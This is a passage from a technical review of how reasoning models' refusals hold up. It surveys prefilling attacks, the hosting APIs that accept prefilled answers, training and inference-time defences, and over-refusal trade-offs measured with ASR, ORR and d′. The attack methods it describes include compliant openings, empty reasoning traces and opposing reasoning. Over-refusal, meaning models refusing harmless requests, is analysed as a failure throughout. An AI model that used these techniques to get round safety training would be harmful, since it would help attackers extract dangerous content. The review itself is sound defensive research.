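| DeepSeek-distilled Llama3-8B | 49.8% → 39.3% | 53.0% → 50.2% | 23.6% → 28.8% |
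| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen2-14B | 65.8% → 32.9% | 61.0% → 53.7% | 26.2% → 25.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% → 97.8% | 100% → 98.7% | 0.0% → 1.6% |

In four of the five models, prefilling harmed the reasoning much more than the answer. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose scores both fell by a little over one point here. On a second test set, its answer score fell by 7.6 points and its reasoning score by 5.6. According to the paper, prefilling increased disagreement in every model, but in the distilled Qwen2-14B, disagreement fell slightly on StrongREJECT.

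The first column probably overstates how unsafe the reasoning became. If only 52.1% of Gemma's traces had been safe while 97.4% of its answers were, trace and answer would have differed in safety at least 45.3% of the time, but the paper reports 37.4%. The column must therefore leave out traces that the guard model classified as safe but that lacked such a sentence. At least 60% of Gemma's prefilled traces were safe by the paper's full definition.

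Zhou and colleagues call the disagreement "deceptive safety alignment", which suggests intent that the data can't show. When Gemma refuses after someone has corrupted its reasoning, its refusal has survived the attack. The harmful trace is still a problem if users can read it, and the disagreement means the trace doesn't reliably predict what the model will do.

They attribute the gap to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. As evidence, they report that activations for harmful and harmless requests differ more just before the answer than just before the reasoning. But if the input includes the finished reasoning by then, the activations will reflect everything the model has written about each request, and that alone could make them differ more.

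### Whether more reasoning time helps

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) is a major source of the hope that reasoning would make models harder to attack. Researchers at OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini different amounts of time to reason, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading instructions inserted, the attacks' success rate usually fell as reasoning time grew, in many cases towards zero.

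For harmful requests, longer reasoning helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks but did little against an automated attacker that could keep rewording the request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the weaker result to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request, so the model's answer might not have broken its policy even though the grader counted it as a successful attack.

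Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Each level had only 20 successful prompts, so the middle levels can't be ranked, and by a rough calculation the difference between the lowest and highest levels is only slightly larger than chance would explain.

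None of these attacks supplied the start of the model's output. The closest was a prompt that made the model reason less, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. Prefilling an empty trace goes further by removing the reasoning entirely. A company that hosts a model can monitor it for unusually short reasoning, but no one does this when an attacker runs an open-weight model.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning improved resistance to instructions hidden in documents. It made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' finding that forcing models to reason past their natural stopping point changed few answers.

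When Wu and colleagues judged the trace instead of the answer, safety on harmful requests fell by 20 to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. Their explanation is that each extra token is another chance to write something harmful. At a risk of 0.01% per token, the chance of harmful text somewhere in the trace is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. A trace that has settled on refusing probably carries almost no further risk, so this estimate is too high for many requests. But the per-token risk would still explain why extra reasoning can make the traces less safe without changing the answers.

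Safety training also seems to affect how much reasoning time helps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation improves robustness more in models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain the pattern. If this applies to refusals, longer reasoning can't replace training that makes refusals robust.

### Which services still accept prefilled answers

Anthropic used to promote prefilling as a way to control the format of an answer. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response*, offered it only with extended reasoning off. The company has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. Its *Migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 says that a prefilled message returns an error, as it did with Fable 5. The withdrawal seems to have begun with Claude 4.6, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026),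 a changelog from the software company Agno.

Anthropic's API reference, *Create a Message*, still describes prefilling for models that support it, and one exception for models that don't. If a model stops partway through an answer and refuses, a developer can pass the partial text to another eligible model to continue. The text has to match what the first model wrote, so users can't supply their own opening.

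DeepSeek, by contrast, allows the most prefilling. Its *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* describes how to supply the start of an answer, and its *Chat Completions API* also accepts supplied reasoning along with it. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* documents a similar feature for answers, and Huawei Cloud offers one for the DeepSeek-V3.2 model it hosts. SiliconFlow, another hosting service, accepts prefilled answers for models that don't reason and for Qwen3 with reasoning off, but not for DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues also list Gemini and Mistral among the services that accept supplied openings.

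SiliconFlow's rule and Anthropic's old one allow prefilling only when the model has no reasoning trace, the condition under which GPT-OSS-120B's resistance collapsed. Blocking prefilling altogether protects a hosted model even if its refusals are shallow. A developer who reports that a hosted model resists prefilled answers should therefore say whether the model refused after the prefilled opening or the interface rejected the prefill.

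## Choosing how to train a refusal that holds

A developer who wants refusals to hold has to choose whether the model can revisit its decision about whether to refuse. If it can, it may recover after someone else has started a harmful answer for it, but an argument may also lead it to abandon a correct refusal. Preventing the model from revisiting its decision rules out both.

Experiments have tested each danger separately. Opposing reasoning reversed five or six of ten reliable refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, and prefilled answers worked on every open-weight model that Struppek and colleagues surveyed. The link between them is mostly inferred, because neither study checked whether the models most easily argued out of a refusal are also the best at recovering from a prefilled answer.

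The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds, because whether a decision can change is separate from how much of the answer it governs. In a shallowly aligned model, the decision governs only the first few words. If it kept influencing every later word, the model could break off after a bad opening without reconsidering its decision.

In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both how firm a model's decision is and how well the same model resists prefilling. Their method trains a model to write COMPLY or REFUSE before each reply. On 104 harmful requests, they first overwrote the decision with COMPLY. Untrained models then mostly gave harmful replies, while the trained ones stayed much safer. Next they wrote REFUSE and prefilled the first few tokens of a harmful reply after it. In untrained models, a handful of tokens removed most of the protection. The trained Llama-3.1-8B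 kept much of its protection after short prefills and lost it gradually as the prefills got longer. The trained Qwen3-8B gained little, and with longer prefills it did about as badly as the untrained version.

After the same training, both models almost never chose COMPLY for a harmful request, however Ma and colleagues varied the sampling. But when the researchers replaced the decision to refuse with COMPLY, only one model recovered and refused. Two models can't establish a general rule, but they show that a model can almost always decide to refuse and still fail to recover when that decision is replaced. The experiment doesn't test whether either model would resist an argument for complying, because the researchers gave no reasons when they replaced the decision.

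To compare the training methods, suppose a user asks for a text message that poses as a bank to get customers to reveal their passwords, and someone has prefilled the model's answer with "Sure, here is a message most people will trust". Suppose also that a bank employee asks for a text warning customers about such messages, and the prefilled answer begins "I can't help with phishing". A good method would lead the model to refuse the first request and answer the second despite these openings.

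### Practising the return to a refusal

Recovery training adds a kind of example that ordinary safety training lacks. In the version Qi and colleagues proposed, each example consists of a harmful request, the first tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The bad start stays in context and the model learns to write only what follows it, as in the self-check version of Chain-of-Guardrail.

A training example for the phishing request might read "Sure, here is a message most people will trust: I can't help with this." The switch is abrupt, but training on it teaches the model that it can still refuse after a compliant opening.

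Recovery training works well against the attack it targets. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found that it cut the success rate of prefilled answers against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 23.0% to 0.8%. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer prefills and found that, after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B refused 58.1% of AdvBench requests with recovery training and 0.4% without it. Both of these refusal rates are probably too low, because the researchers checked only the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases.

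Further fine-tuning can also easily undo recovery training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma model on harmless instructions, and within 50 steps its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill fell from about 90% to 10%. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could remove the protection without noticing. Recovery training didn't protect Gemma against AutoDAN either, an attack that rewrites the user's prompt. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the original.

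For reasoning models, the bad start can also come in the trace. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first measured how readily models follow such a start. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from one model, prefilled them into the traces of others, and counted safe answers to the 313 StrongREJECT requests:

| Model | Own reasoning | Start from the least safe model (distilled Qwen-1.5B) | Start from the distilled Qwen-32B |
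|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

The paper reports a 36.4% drop in safety with the worse start and a 91.7% rise with the better one. Those are averages of relative changes, and most of the second figure comes from the smallest model, whose safety rose from 14.0% to 51.1%. The average drop was about 21 percentage points and the average rise about 20, so good and bad starts had effects of similar size. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which is safer than either source of the borrowed reasoning, became less safe with both.

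Peng and colleagues' remedy, RECAP, trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning, whether that reasoning leads toward complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Some training requests of each kind come with the start of such reasoning already written. The model continues from there and earns a reward only if its final answer is right. Of the 5,000 training requests, 1,000 are harmful, 1,000 are harmless but easily mistaken for harmful, and 3,000 are mathematics problems, which never come with flawed reasoning.

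RECAP uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that several other methods here also use. The model writes a group of outputs for each request, and each output i gets an advantage based on its reward R:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

If two of four outputs get a reward of 1 and the other two get 0, the first two have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so training makes the first two more likely and the others less likely. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. RECAP applies the update only to tokens after the supplied reasoning.

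In the phishing example, the trace might begin with a plan to make the message look like a fraud alert. For the warning text, it might begin with the claim that anything about phishing is off limits. The model has to abandon the opening in both cases, and a model that refused after every odd-looking start would lose the reward for the warning text. RECAP is the most direct answer to the dilemma because it rewards the model for changing course only when the request justifies it.

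RECAP improved safety by an average of 12.3% on plainly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones, compared with the same reinforcement learning without flawed starts. Models trained with RECAP also scored 7.8% higher on answering harmless requests. The paper reports that they stayed safe when an attacker replaced the whole reasoning trace or repeatedly reset it. Developers have to tune the share and length of the flawed starts, because these control a trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

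A model could also score well in training by learning to distrust all supplied reasoning and do the opposite. The ordinary requests in the training mix discourage this, but prefilling correct reasoning after training would test for it directly. RECAP also never starts an example inside the answer, so the model hasn't practised responding when an attacker leaves the trace empty and prefills the answer with "Sure, here is a message most people will trust".

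### Training the later tokens directly

Another way to deepen a refusal is to target the later tokens of an answer directly. Bach and colleagues argue that safety training changes these tokens too little because the learning signal weakens as the answer goes on. To find what the training missed, they compare the chat model with its base model partway through a harmful answer and pick the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the chat model. Most of these are punctuation, formatting and common words, so the method does more than ban dangerous vocabulary.

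Further training then penalises high scores for those tokens on 330 harmful request-and-answer pairs. To preserve other abilities, the model also learns from mathematics problems to imitate a "teacher" whose score for each token is:

teacher = 1.2 × chat model − 0.2 × base model

If a token scores 2 in the chat model and 4 in the base model, it scores 1.6 in the teacher. The teacher is further from the base model than the chat model is, in the same direction the original safety training took.

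| Model | Prefill success before | Prefill success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The paper also tested Qi and colleagues' simpler recovery examples on Llama-2, where the two methods scored nearly the same (0.5% and 0.8%). The main results cover general knowledge and reasoning but not over-refusal.

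A frequently quoted comparison from the same paper, 44.5% attack success against 69.3 to 73.4% for other methods, comes from a different experiment. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless instructions, which weakened their refusals, and then used the method to repair them. The higher figures are for three techniques for preserving safety during fine-tuning. Attack success was 47.4% before fine-tuning, so the repair restored roughly the original resistance, which was poor. That baseline doesn't match any in the table, but it is almost the same as the 47.5% the paper reports for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with only four prefilled tokens. The repair experiment may have used that weaker attack, in which case 44.5% isn't comparable with the 14.8% in the table.

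Bach and colleagues also claim that their training improves deliberation. Under prefilling, the share of Qwen-3-8B's answers that explicitly discussed safety rose from 37.8% to 60.2%, and most of those answers were now safe. But the answers that didn't discuss safety improved almost as much. After training, 196 of the 231 answers that discussed safety were safe (85%), as were 125 of the 153 that didn't (82%), so the discussion seems to have made little difference to whether an answer was safe.

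Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, offer another explanation for why later tokens fail: the model loses track of the harm. They trained a probe on Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations at the end of each request to distinguish 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones. The probe was over 98% accurate at that point, but did little better than chance after the forced opening "Sure, here is".

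As with the refusal cliff, though, a probe gives weak evidence when it is applied away from the position where it was trained. Zhang and colleagues trained probes at many depths within answers. These probes read the activations at specially inserted tokens and distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. The information was still available hundreds of tokens into the answer, so the problem seems to be that the model doesn't use it when choosing the next word.

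Zhou and colleagues' method, Causal GRPO, starts the model from forced openings and half-finished harmful answers, samples a group of continuations, and penalises each token that stays close to the harmful request. Closeness is the cosine similarity cₜ between two vectors from a second probe, one for the original request and one for the text up to token t. The penalty for a continuation is:

penalty = Σ max(0, cₜ − 0.2)

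If the similarity stays at 0.6, the penalty is 0.4 per token, so a 50-token phishing message receives a total penalty of 20. If the model breaks off after five tokens and the similarity then falls below 0.2, the total is 2. A separate reward for general quality stops the model from avoiding the penalty by writing nothing.

The reward can favour refusals only if the similarity falls when the model refuses, which conflicts with the paper's stated aim. Zhou and colleagues want the model to keep representing the request as harmful whether it is writing "Sure" or "I cannot". If it did so perfectly, and the probe detected it, the reward would penalise each token of a refusal as much as each token of a phishing message. The training may therefore work simply because the model practises breaking off. Repeating the first probe experiment on the trained model, with a new probe at each position, would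 help show what changed.

After Causal GRPO training, the success rate of prefilled openings fell from between 11% and 51% to 0% in all four models tested. The training uses this same attack, so it is the easiest one to resist. CodeChameleon, which hides requests in encrypted text and code, still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Unlike RECAP, Causal GRPO uses forced starts only for harmful requests, so the model gets no practice at recovering when it starts to refuse a harmless one with "I can't help with phishing". The main results don't measure over-refusal.

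### Reasoning over written rules

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that trains models to reason about a written safety policy. Given the phishing request, a model trained this way might note in its reasoning trace that the policy has a rule against fraud, and then refuse.

The method may help explain why GPT-OSS-20B resisted prefilled reasoning so well and also refused so many harmless requests, though other parts of its training may be responsible. GPT-OSS-120B, from the same family, refused far less often when its trace was empty, which suggests that training a model to reason about rules offers little protection if an attacker can skip the reasoning.

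In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) change what the model reasons about. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, has the model summarise the answer it would give, then check that summary against the safety rules before answering or refusing. A disguise can hide the purpose of a request, but the planned answer often reveals it. The request for a phishing message may look innocent if the user presents it as part of a novel, but a plan to write an urgent text from a bank with a link to a fake login page is easier to recognise as phishing.

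The training set has 80,426 examples, 35,175 harmful and 45,251 harmless. Nearly two thirds of the examples use the phrasing of known attacks, including 29,072 harmless ones, so the model can't treat an elaborate story as proof of bad intent. Ordinary models refuse to plan harmful answers, so the researchers used an uncensored model to write the plans. Another model then explained which rule each plan broke. Fine-tuning teaches the new model to write a plan, check it against the rules and give a final answer.

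Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe answers from 50.1% to 90.5%, averaged over eight conditions (no attack and seven kinds of attack). A version trained with GRPO reached 99.3%. Llama Guard both judged these answers and supplied the reward for the GRPO training, but two other judges gave the GRPO version similar scores. Refusals of the harmless requests in XSTest fell from 6.4% to 2.8% with fine-tuning and 0.8% with GRPO. However, the GRPO version of Qwen2.5-7B refused 11.2% of harmless requests phrased like attacks, up from 0.8% in the original model.

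To compare the two kinds of reasoning, Cao and colleagues used the same requests to build their own version of deliberative alignment, which checks the request instead of a planned answer. Across two attacks, it gave safe answers 90.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for fine-tuned Answer-Then-Check. The difference was 16 of 313 requests on one attack and 4 of 313 on the other. Over-refusal was about the same. Planning the answer first may help a little, but the comparison doesn't test OpenAI's own training.

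Cao and colleagues also say that 500 examples can perform comparably to the full set. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average safety score was 0.89 with 500 examples and 0.94 with the full set. The smaller set does well for its size, but it leaves nearly twice as many failures.

Answer-Then-Check repeatedly trains the model to reject harmful starts that it wrote itself, and the paper reports better resistance to prefilled answers than in the original models. But the check always comes between the plan and the answer, so an attacker who can write text after that point could skip it, and the model would then have to stop partway through its answer. The plan can also contain harmful material. A company that hosts the model can hide the plan from users, but anyone running an open-weight copy can read it. Cao and colleagues found that the GRPO version, which was also rewarded for safe plans, largely avoided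 harmful material in its plans.

### Checking again while the answer is under way

Any-Depth Alignment adds a check at regular intervals during the answer, without changing the model's weights. It relies on the header, a short sequence of tokens that marks the start of a chat model's reply. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to refuse right after this header, and Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often triggers a refusal there too. The method makes the model repeat the same shallow decision with part of the answer in view, rather than making the original decision deeper.

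In the simpler version, the system pauses the answer, inserts the header in a separate copy of the conversation and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the system stops the original answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the answer. In the other version, a probe reads the activations at the inserted header, without generating extra text, and stops the answer if it detects harm. Zhang and colleagues trained this probe on 30,000 conversations, sampled every 25 tokens.

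These are their results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | AdvBench requests refused after 500 harmful tokens | Refusals or false alarms on harmless XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 12.8% |
| Header and trial continuation | 90.8% | 6.2% |
| Header and probe | 100% | 0.4% |

The last column makes the two header methods look better than they are, because it counts only the false alarms from their checks. The model's own refusals presumably add to that number. A probe can stop an answer that the model shouldn't have started, but it can't reverse a mistaken refusal, so it doesn't help the bank employee whose answer begins "I can't help with phishing".

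How soon the system catches the phishing message depends on the interval between checks. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking every 100 tokens as one setting, but the model could finish a short text message before the first check. With checks every 25 tokens, the interval they used against disguised prompts, the system could stop the message after a sentence or two. Each check with the probe takes about 25 milliseconds.

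The trial continuation works only as well as the model's original safety training. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 prefilled tokens, but it did worse on a distilled DeepSeek model that refused less reliably to begin with. The probe stayed near 100% on both kinds of open model. Fine-tuning also weakened the probe much less than it weakened recovery training. After 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, the probe still caught over 99% of harmful answers in Gemma.

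Such a check is harder to influence with arguments than the model's own reasoning, because it prompts a fresh decision instead of relying on the trace's conclusion. Arguments can still affect it, since the activations at the inserted header reflect everything written before it, including any argument that the request is harmless. One could test this by running the probe on traces that contain opposing reasoning of several strengths and measuring whether its detection rate falls.

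### Deciding early and in writing

Ma and colleagues start from the opposite idea to recovery training. They reason that if the first few tokens determine the rest of the answer, safety training should put an explicit decision in those tokens. The model begins each response with one line about the user's intent and one line with its decision, then replies accordingly.

The intent line is designed for attacks spread over several messages. A user might ask how banks word their fraud alerts, then which wording gets the fastest response, and finally for a message with a link. Only the last request looks harmful. Writing the intent line makes the model consider the whole conversation before it commits to a response.

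The training data consists of equal numbers of attack conversations and ordinary ones. Because the researchers know which is which, the reward for GRPO needs no judge model:

R = 1 if the final decision is correct and a reply follows it, otherwise 0

Requiring a reply stops the model from writing only REFUSE. The reward covers only the last message, which contains the attack's real request.

| Model | Safe answers to multi-turn attacks | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on XSB |
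|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% → 90.4% | 10.0% → 20.4% | 30.0% → 54.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% → 93.4% | 7.2% → 26.4% | 15.6% → 56.8% |

XSTest and XSB measure over-refusal. The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, but both trained models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. One likely reason is that the harmless training conversations come from everyday chats. Few of these would have mentioned phishing, for example, so the model rarely had to distinguish a phishing message from a warning about phishing. RECAP and Answer-Then-Check train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and both reduced over-refusal. Adding such requests to this training data would be an obvious next experiment.

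The model's protection seems to come from the written decision. When Ma and colleagues trained a version of Llama without the decision line, safety fell on every test set, and it fell below the original model's on attacks written by people. Removing the intent line reduced safety much less. They also claim that training changes the model's predictions most around the decision, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured those changes on the original model's replies, which contain no decision line, so a peak near the decision's usual position could have another cause.

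Attacks written by people also still succeed against the full method 41.5% of the time with Llama and 24.8% with Qwen. Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker can write only the user's messages, so they didn't design the method to withstand prefilling.

### Choosing by who can write the start

For a hosted model whose interface blocks prefilling, the main dangers are disguised requests and reasoning that goes wrong on its own. Answer-Then-Check has the best published balance between safety and avoiding over-refusal on disguised requests. RECAP addresses faulty reasoning more directly, because it trains the model to abandon it. With either method, the host can also add checks while the model is answering, because it controls the software that runs the model.

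An open-weight model is harder to protect. Whoever runs it can leave out the checks, prefill any part of the output and fine-tune the model further, so only protection built into the weights helps, and even that may not last. Recovery training on answers at least defeats the easiest attack, which is to prefill a few words. For a reasoning model, the training should include bad starts in both the trace and the answer, because training on one doesn't necessarily help with the other.

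Whichever method a developer chooses, the training data should include responses to harmless requests that start with a mistaken refusal and then correct it by helping. Otherwise, the model's resistance to bad starts may come partly from a general reluctance to help.

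## Checking what the training changed

If a model complies with fewer harmful requests after training, it may recognise harm better, or it may only be refusing more of everything. To find out which, testers can measure ASR and ORR on the same requests before and after training, with the same scorer and sampling settings. They can then repeat the stance-change test, which checks whether the answer changes when the reasoning switches between favouring refusal and favouring compliance.

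Averaging the correct rates on the two kinds of request gives a quick summary:

balanced rate = ((100 − ASR) + (100 − ORR)) / 2

A model that either refuses every request or answers every request scores 50%. Training raises the score only if it increases the refusal rate by more percentage points on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

### Nine defences on four models

Ri and colleagues tested nine published defences on the four models from their other experiments. Three of the defences leave the weights alone and intervene while the model reasons:

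- SafePath starts every trace with the sentence "Let's think about safety first."
- PSR (progressive self-reflection) pauses the reasoning every 32 tokens and asks the model whether the text so far is harmful. If the model answers yes, the system discards the last 32 tokens and samples them again, up to four times per request.
- SafeRemind inserts a reminder to consider whether the request is harmful when the model seems to be settling on a decision. It detects this from the entropy of the next token, H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write. The reminder appears when H falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below its recent average, at most three times per request.

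The cells below give ASR / ORR, with the balanced rate in brackets. Ri and colleagues report ASR and ORR, and the balanced rate comes from the formula above.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 (53.6) | 70.6 / 21.2 (54.1) | 47.3 / 38.5 (57.1) | 26.5 / 44.9 (64.3) |
| PSR | 86.9 / 6.1 (53.5) | 38.0 / 43.5 (59.3) | 32.7 / 70.6 (48.4) | 29.8 / 42.7 (63.8) |
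| SafeRemind | 80.8 / 11.0 (54.1) | 32.5 / 44.9 (61.3) | 33.3 / 70.4 (48.2) | 21.3 / 49.2 (64.8) |
| SafePath | 68.2 / 13.5 (59.2) | 30.7 / 49.1 (60.1) | 31.9 / 71.9 (48.1) | 22.5 / 48.8 (64.4) |

The other six defences train the model further:

- STAR-1 fine-tunes it on 1,000 safety-reasoning traces written in the style of GPT-4.
- SafeKey builds on STAR-1 and adds training on the key sentence, where a trace turns towards a safe answer.
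- R1-ACT uses 959 short traces that call a harmful request harmful and stop reasoning there.
- ThinkSafe has the model write its own traces, nudging it towards refusal on harmful requests. A guard model filters out the unsafe ones before training.
- STAIR fine-tunes on 20,000 examples, then samples branching lines of reasoning and trains the model to prefer the better branches.
- RAPO fine-tunes on safety reasoning, then uses GRPO to reward an amount of safety analysis that fits the risk of the request.

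| Training | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 (53.6) | 47.3 / 38.5 (57.1) | 26.5 / 44.9 (64.3) |
| STAR-1 | 41.0 / 45.5 (56.8) | 35.8 / 45.3 (59.5) | 71.7 / 14.8 (56.8) |
| SafeKey | 56.3 / 28.0 (57.9) | 52.7 / 33.5 (56.9) | 71.0 / 19.4 (54.8) |
| R1-ACT | 57.0 / 37.8 (52.6) | 53.5 / 39.2 (53.7) | 54.6 / 46.7 (49.4) |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 (62.3) | 40.8 / 40.8 (59.2) | 18.8 / 52.3 (64.5) |
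| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 (65.2) | 55.4 / 53.4 (45.6) | 44.0 / 67.5 (44.3) |
| STAIR | 53.8 / 45.3 (50.5) | 47.5 / 38.8 (56.9) | 26.4 / 68.6 (52.5) |

All six also raised over-refusal in Olmo-3-7B-Think. RAPO reduced the attack success rate the most relative to the increase in over-refusal. The attack success rate fell from 70.6% to 17.7%, while the over-refusal rate rose from 21.2% to 49.9%. The balanced rate rose from 54.1% to 66.2%, the highest in the evaluation.

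No defence lowered both error rates in any of the four models. Most lowered the attack success rate (ASR) and raised the over-refusal rate (ORR), a few did the reverse, and some made both worse. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mainly move refusals between harmful and harmless requests without improving the trade-off.

Yong and Bach used 50 examples from STAR-1 to repair self-jailbreaking but did not report an over-refusal rate (ORR). When Ri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the full STAR-1 set, its ORR rose from 6.0% to 45.5%. Training on 50 examples may cause a smaller increase, but ORR still needs to be measured after the repair.

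### Whether the defences only trade one error for the other

The balanced rates vary too much for the methods to be only trading compliance with harmless requests for refusal of harmful ones, point for point. ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-8B's balanced rate from 53.6% to 62.3%, while STAR-1 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 64.3% to 56.8%. All three inference-time defences pushed Phi-4-Reasoning's rate below 50%, which means the model refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones. With PSR, for example, it refused 70.6% of the harmless requests and 67.3% of the harmful ones, yet measuring only ASR would have shown a 15-point improvement.

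A higher balanced rate doesn't prove that the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses everything above a cutoff. Qwen3-8B's cutoff is so high that it refuses almost nothing, harmful or not. Lowering the cutoff would increase refusals of harmful requests more than refusals of harmless ones, which would raise the balanced rate even if the scores stayed the same.

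Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two effects. If the danger scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with the same spread, the distance between the centres of the curves is:

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Better discrimination increases d′, but moving the cutoff doesn't change it.

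| Model and defence | Balanced rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none → STAR-1 | 53.6 → 56.8 | 0.43 → 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B, none → SafePath | 53.6 → 59.2 | 0.43 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, none → ThinkSafe | 53.6 → 62.3 | 0.43 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, none → RAPO | 53.6 → 65.2 | 0.43 → 0.78 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, none → RAPO | 54.1 → 66.2 | 0.26 → 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, none → STAR-1 | 64.3 → 56.8 | 0.76 → 0.47 |

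STAR-1 improved Qwen3-8B's balanced rate but lowered its d′, so the gain came entirely from refusing more. ThinkSafe made the model slightly better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. If the original Qwen3-8B had lowered its cutoff until it refused 44.6% of the harmless requests, as the ThinkSafe version does, it would have refused about 62% of the harmful ones. The ThinkSafe version refused 69%. On this estimate, about 49 of the 56 points by which ThinkSafe lowered ASR came from refusing more, and only 7 came from distinguishing the requests better.

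Ri and colleagues are mostly right about ThinkSafe, but "only a trade" is too strong for RAPO on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. It also understates the damage STAR-1 did to GPT-OSS-20B, which got worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The estimate depends on the assumed bell curves, and it is least certain for the original Qwen3-8B, whose refusal rates lie far out in the tails. A tester with access to the model can avoid the assumption by adding a general instruction to be cautious to the untrained model's system prompt, strengthening it until the ORR matches the trained model's, and then comparing the two ASRs.

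RAPO's gains may also have come from training on requests similar to those in the test. Its training included 300 requests from WildJailbreak's training set, and 2,000 of the 2,500 harmful test requests came from the same collection. Its failures on the other two models could be partly technical, since Ri and colleagues had to adapt RAPO's code to the trace formats of Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They also kept each method's published settings for all four models, so tuning those settings to one model might give better results.

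The harmful and harmless pools differ in subject and style as well as in harm, which affects every figure in these tables. Pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one reduces this problem. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a test set of more than 1,000 adversarial requests, each with a harmless counterpart. Ri and colleagues used 500 of the harmful requests but took their harmless ones from other sets. With pairs, a tester can also count how often the model handles both requests correctly. A model that refuses 70% of the harmful requests and answers 55% of the harmless ones could be right about both in 25% to 55% of pairs. If it refuses mainly by subject, the share will be close to 25%.

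### What equal weighting assumes

The balanced rate treats one percentage point of ASR as equally bad as one point of ORR. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-8B's ASR by 56.0 points and raised its ORR by 38.6, so it was worth using if a point of ASR matters at least 0.69 times as much as a point of ORR. STAR-1 improved GPT-OSS-20B only if a point of ASR matters less than 0.67 times as much as a point of ORR. Few developers would weigh them that way, but an operator whose model already has a separate filter might.

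The weights also have to reflect how often each kind of request occurs. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, ThinkSafe's improvement would prevent 56 harmful answers and add about 38,600 mistaken refusals. Ordinary traffic would produce far fewer mistaken refusals than that, because the harmless test requests were mostly chosen to provoke them. To estimate how many, a developer also has to measure over-refusal on a sample of everyday requests.

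### Fewer changes of stance, but not always worse judgement

The inference-time defences are supposed to make the model think harder about safety. Ri and colleagues repeated their stance-change test with each defence, counting all the changes per trace and the ones that had a significant effect on the answer. Of the 24 counts (three defences, four models, two counts each), 22 fell. These are the results for SafePath:

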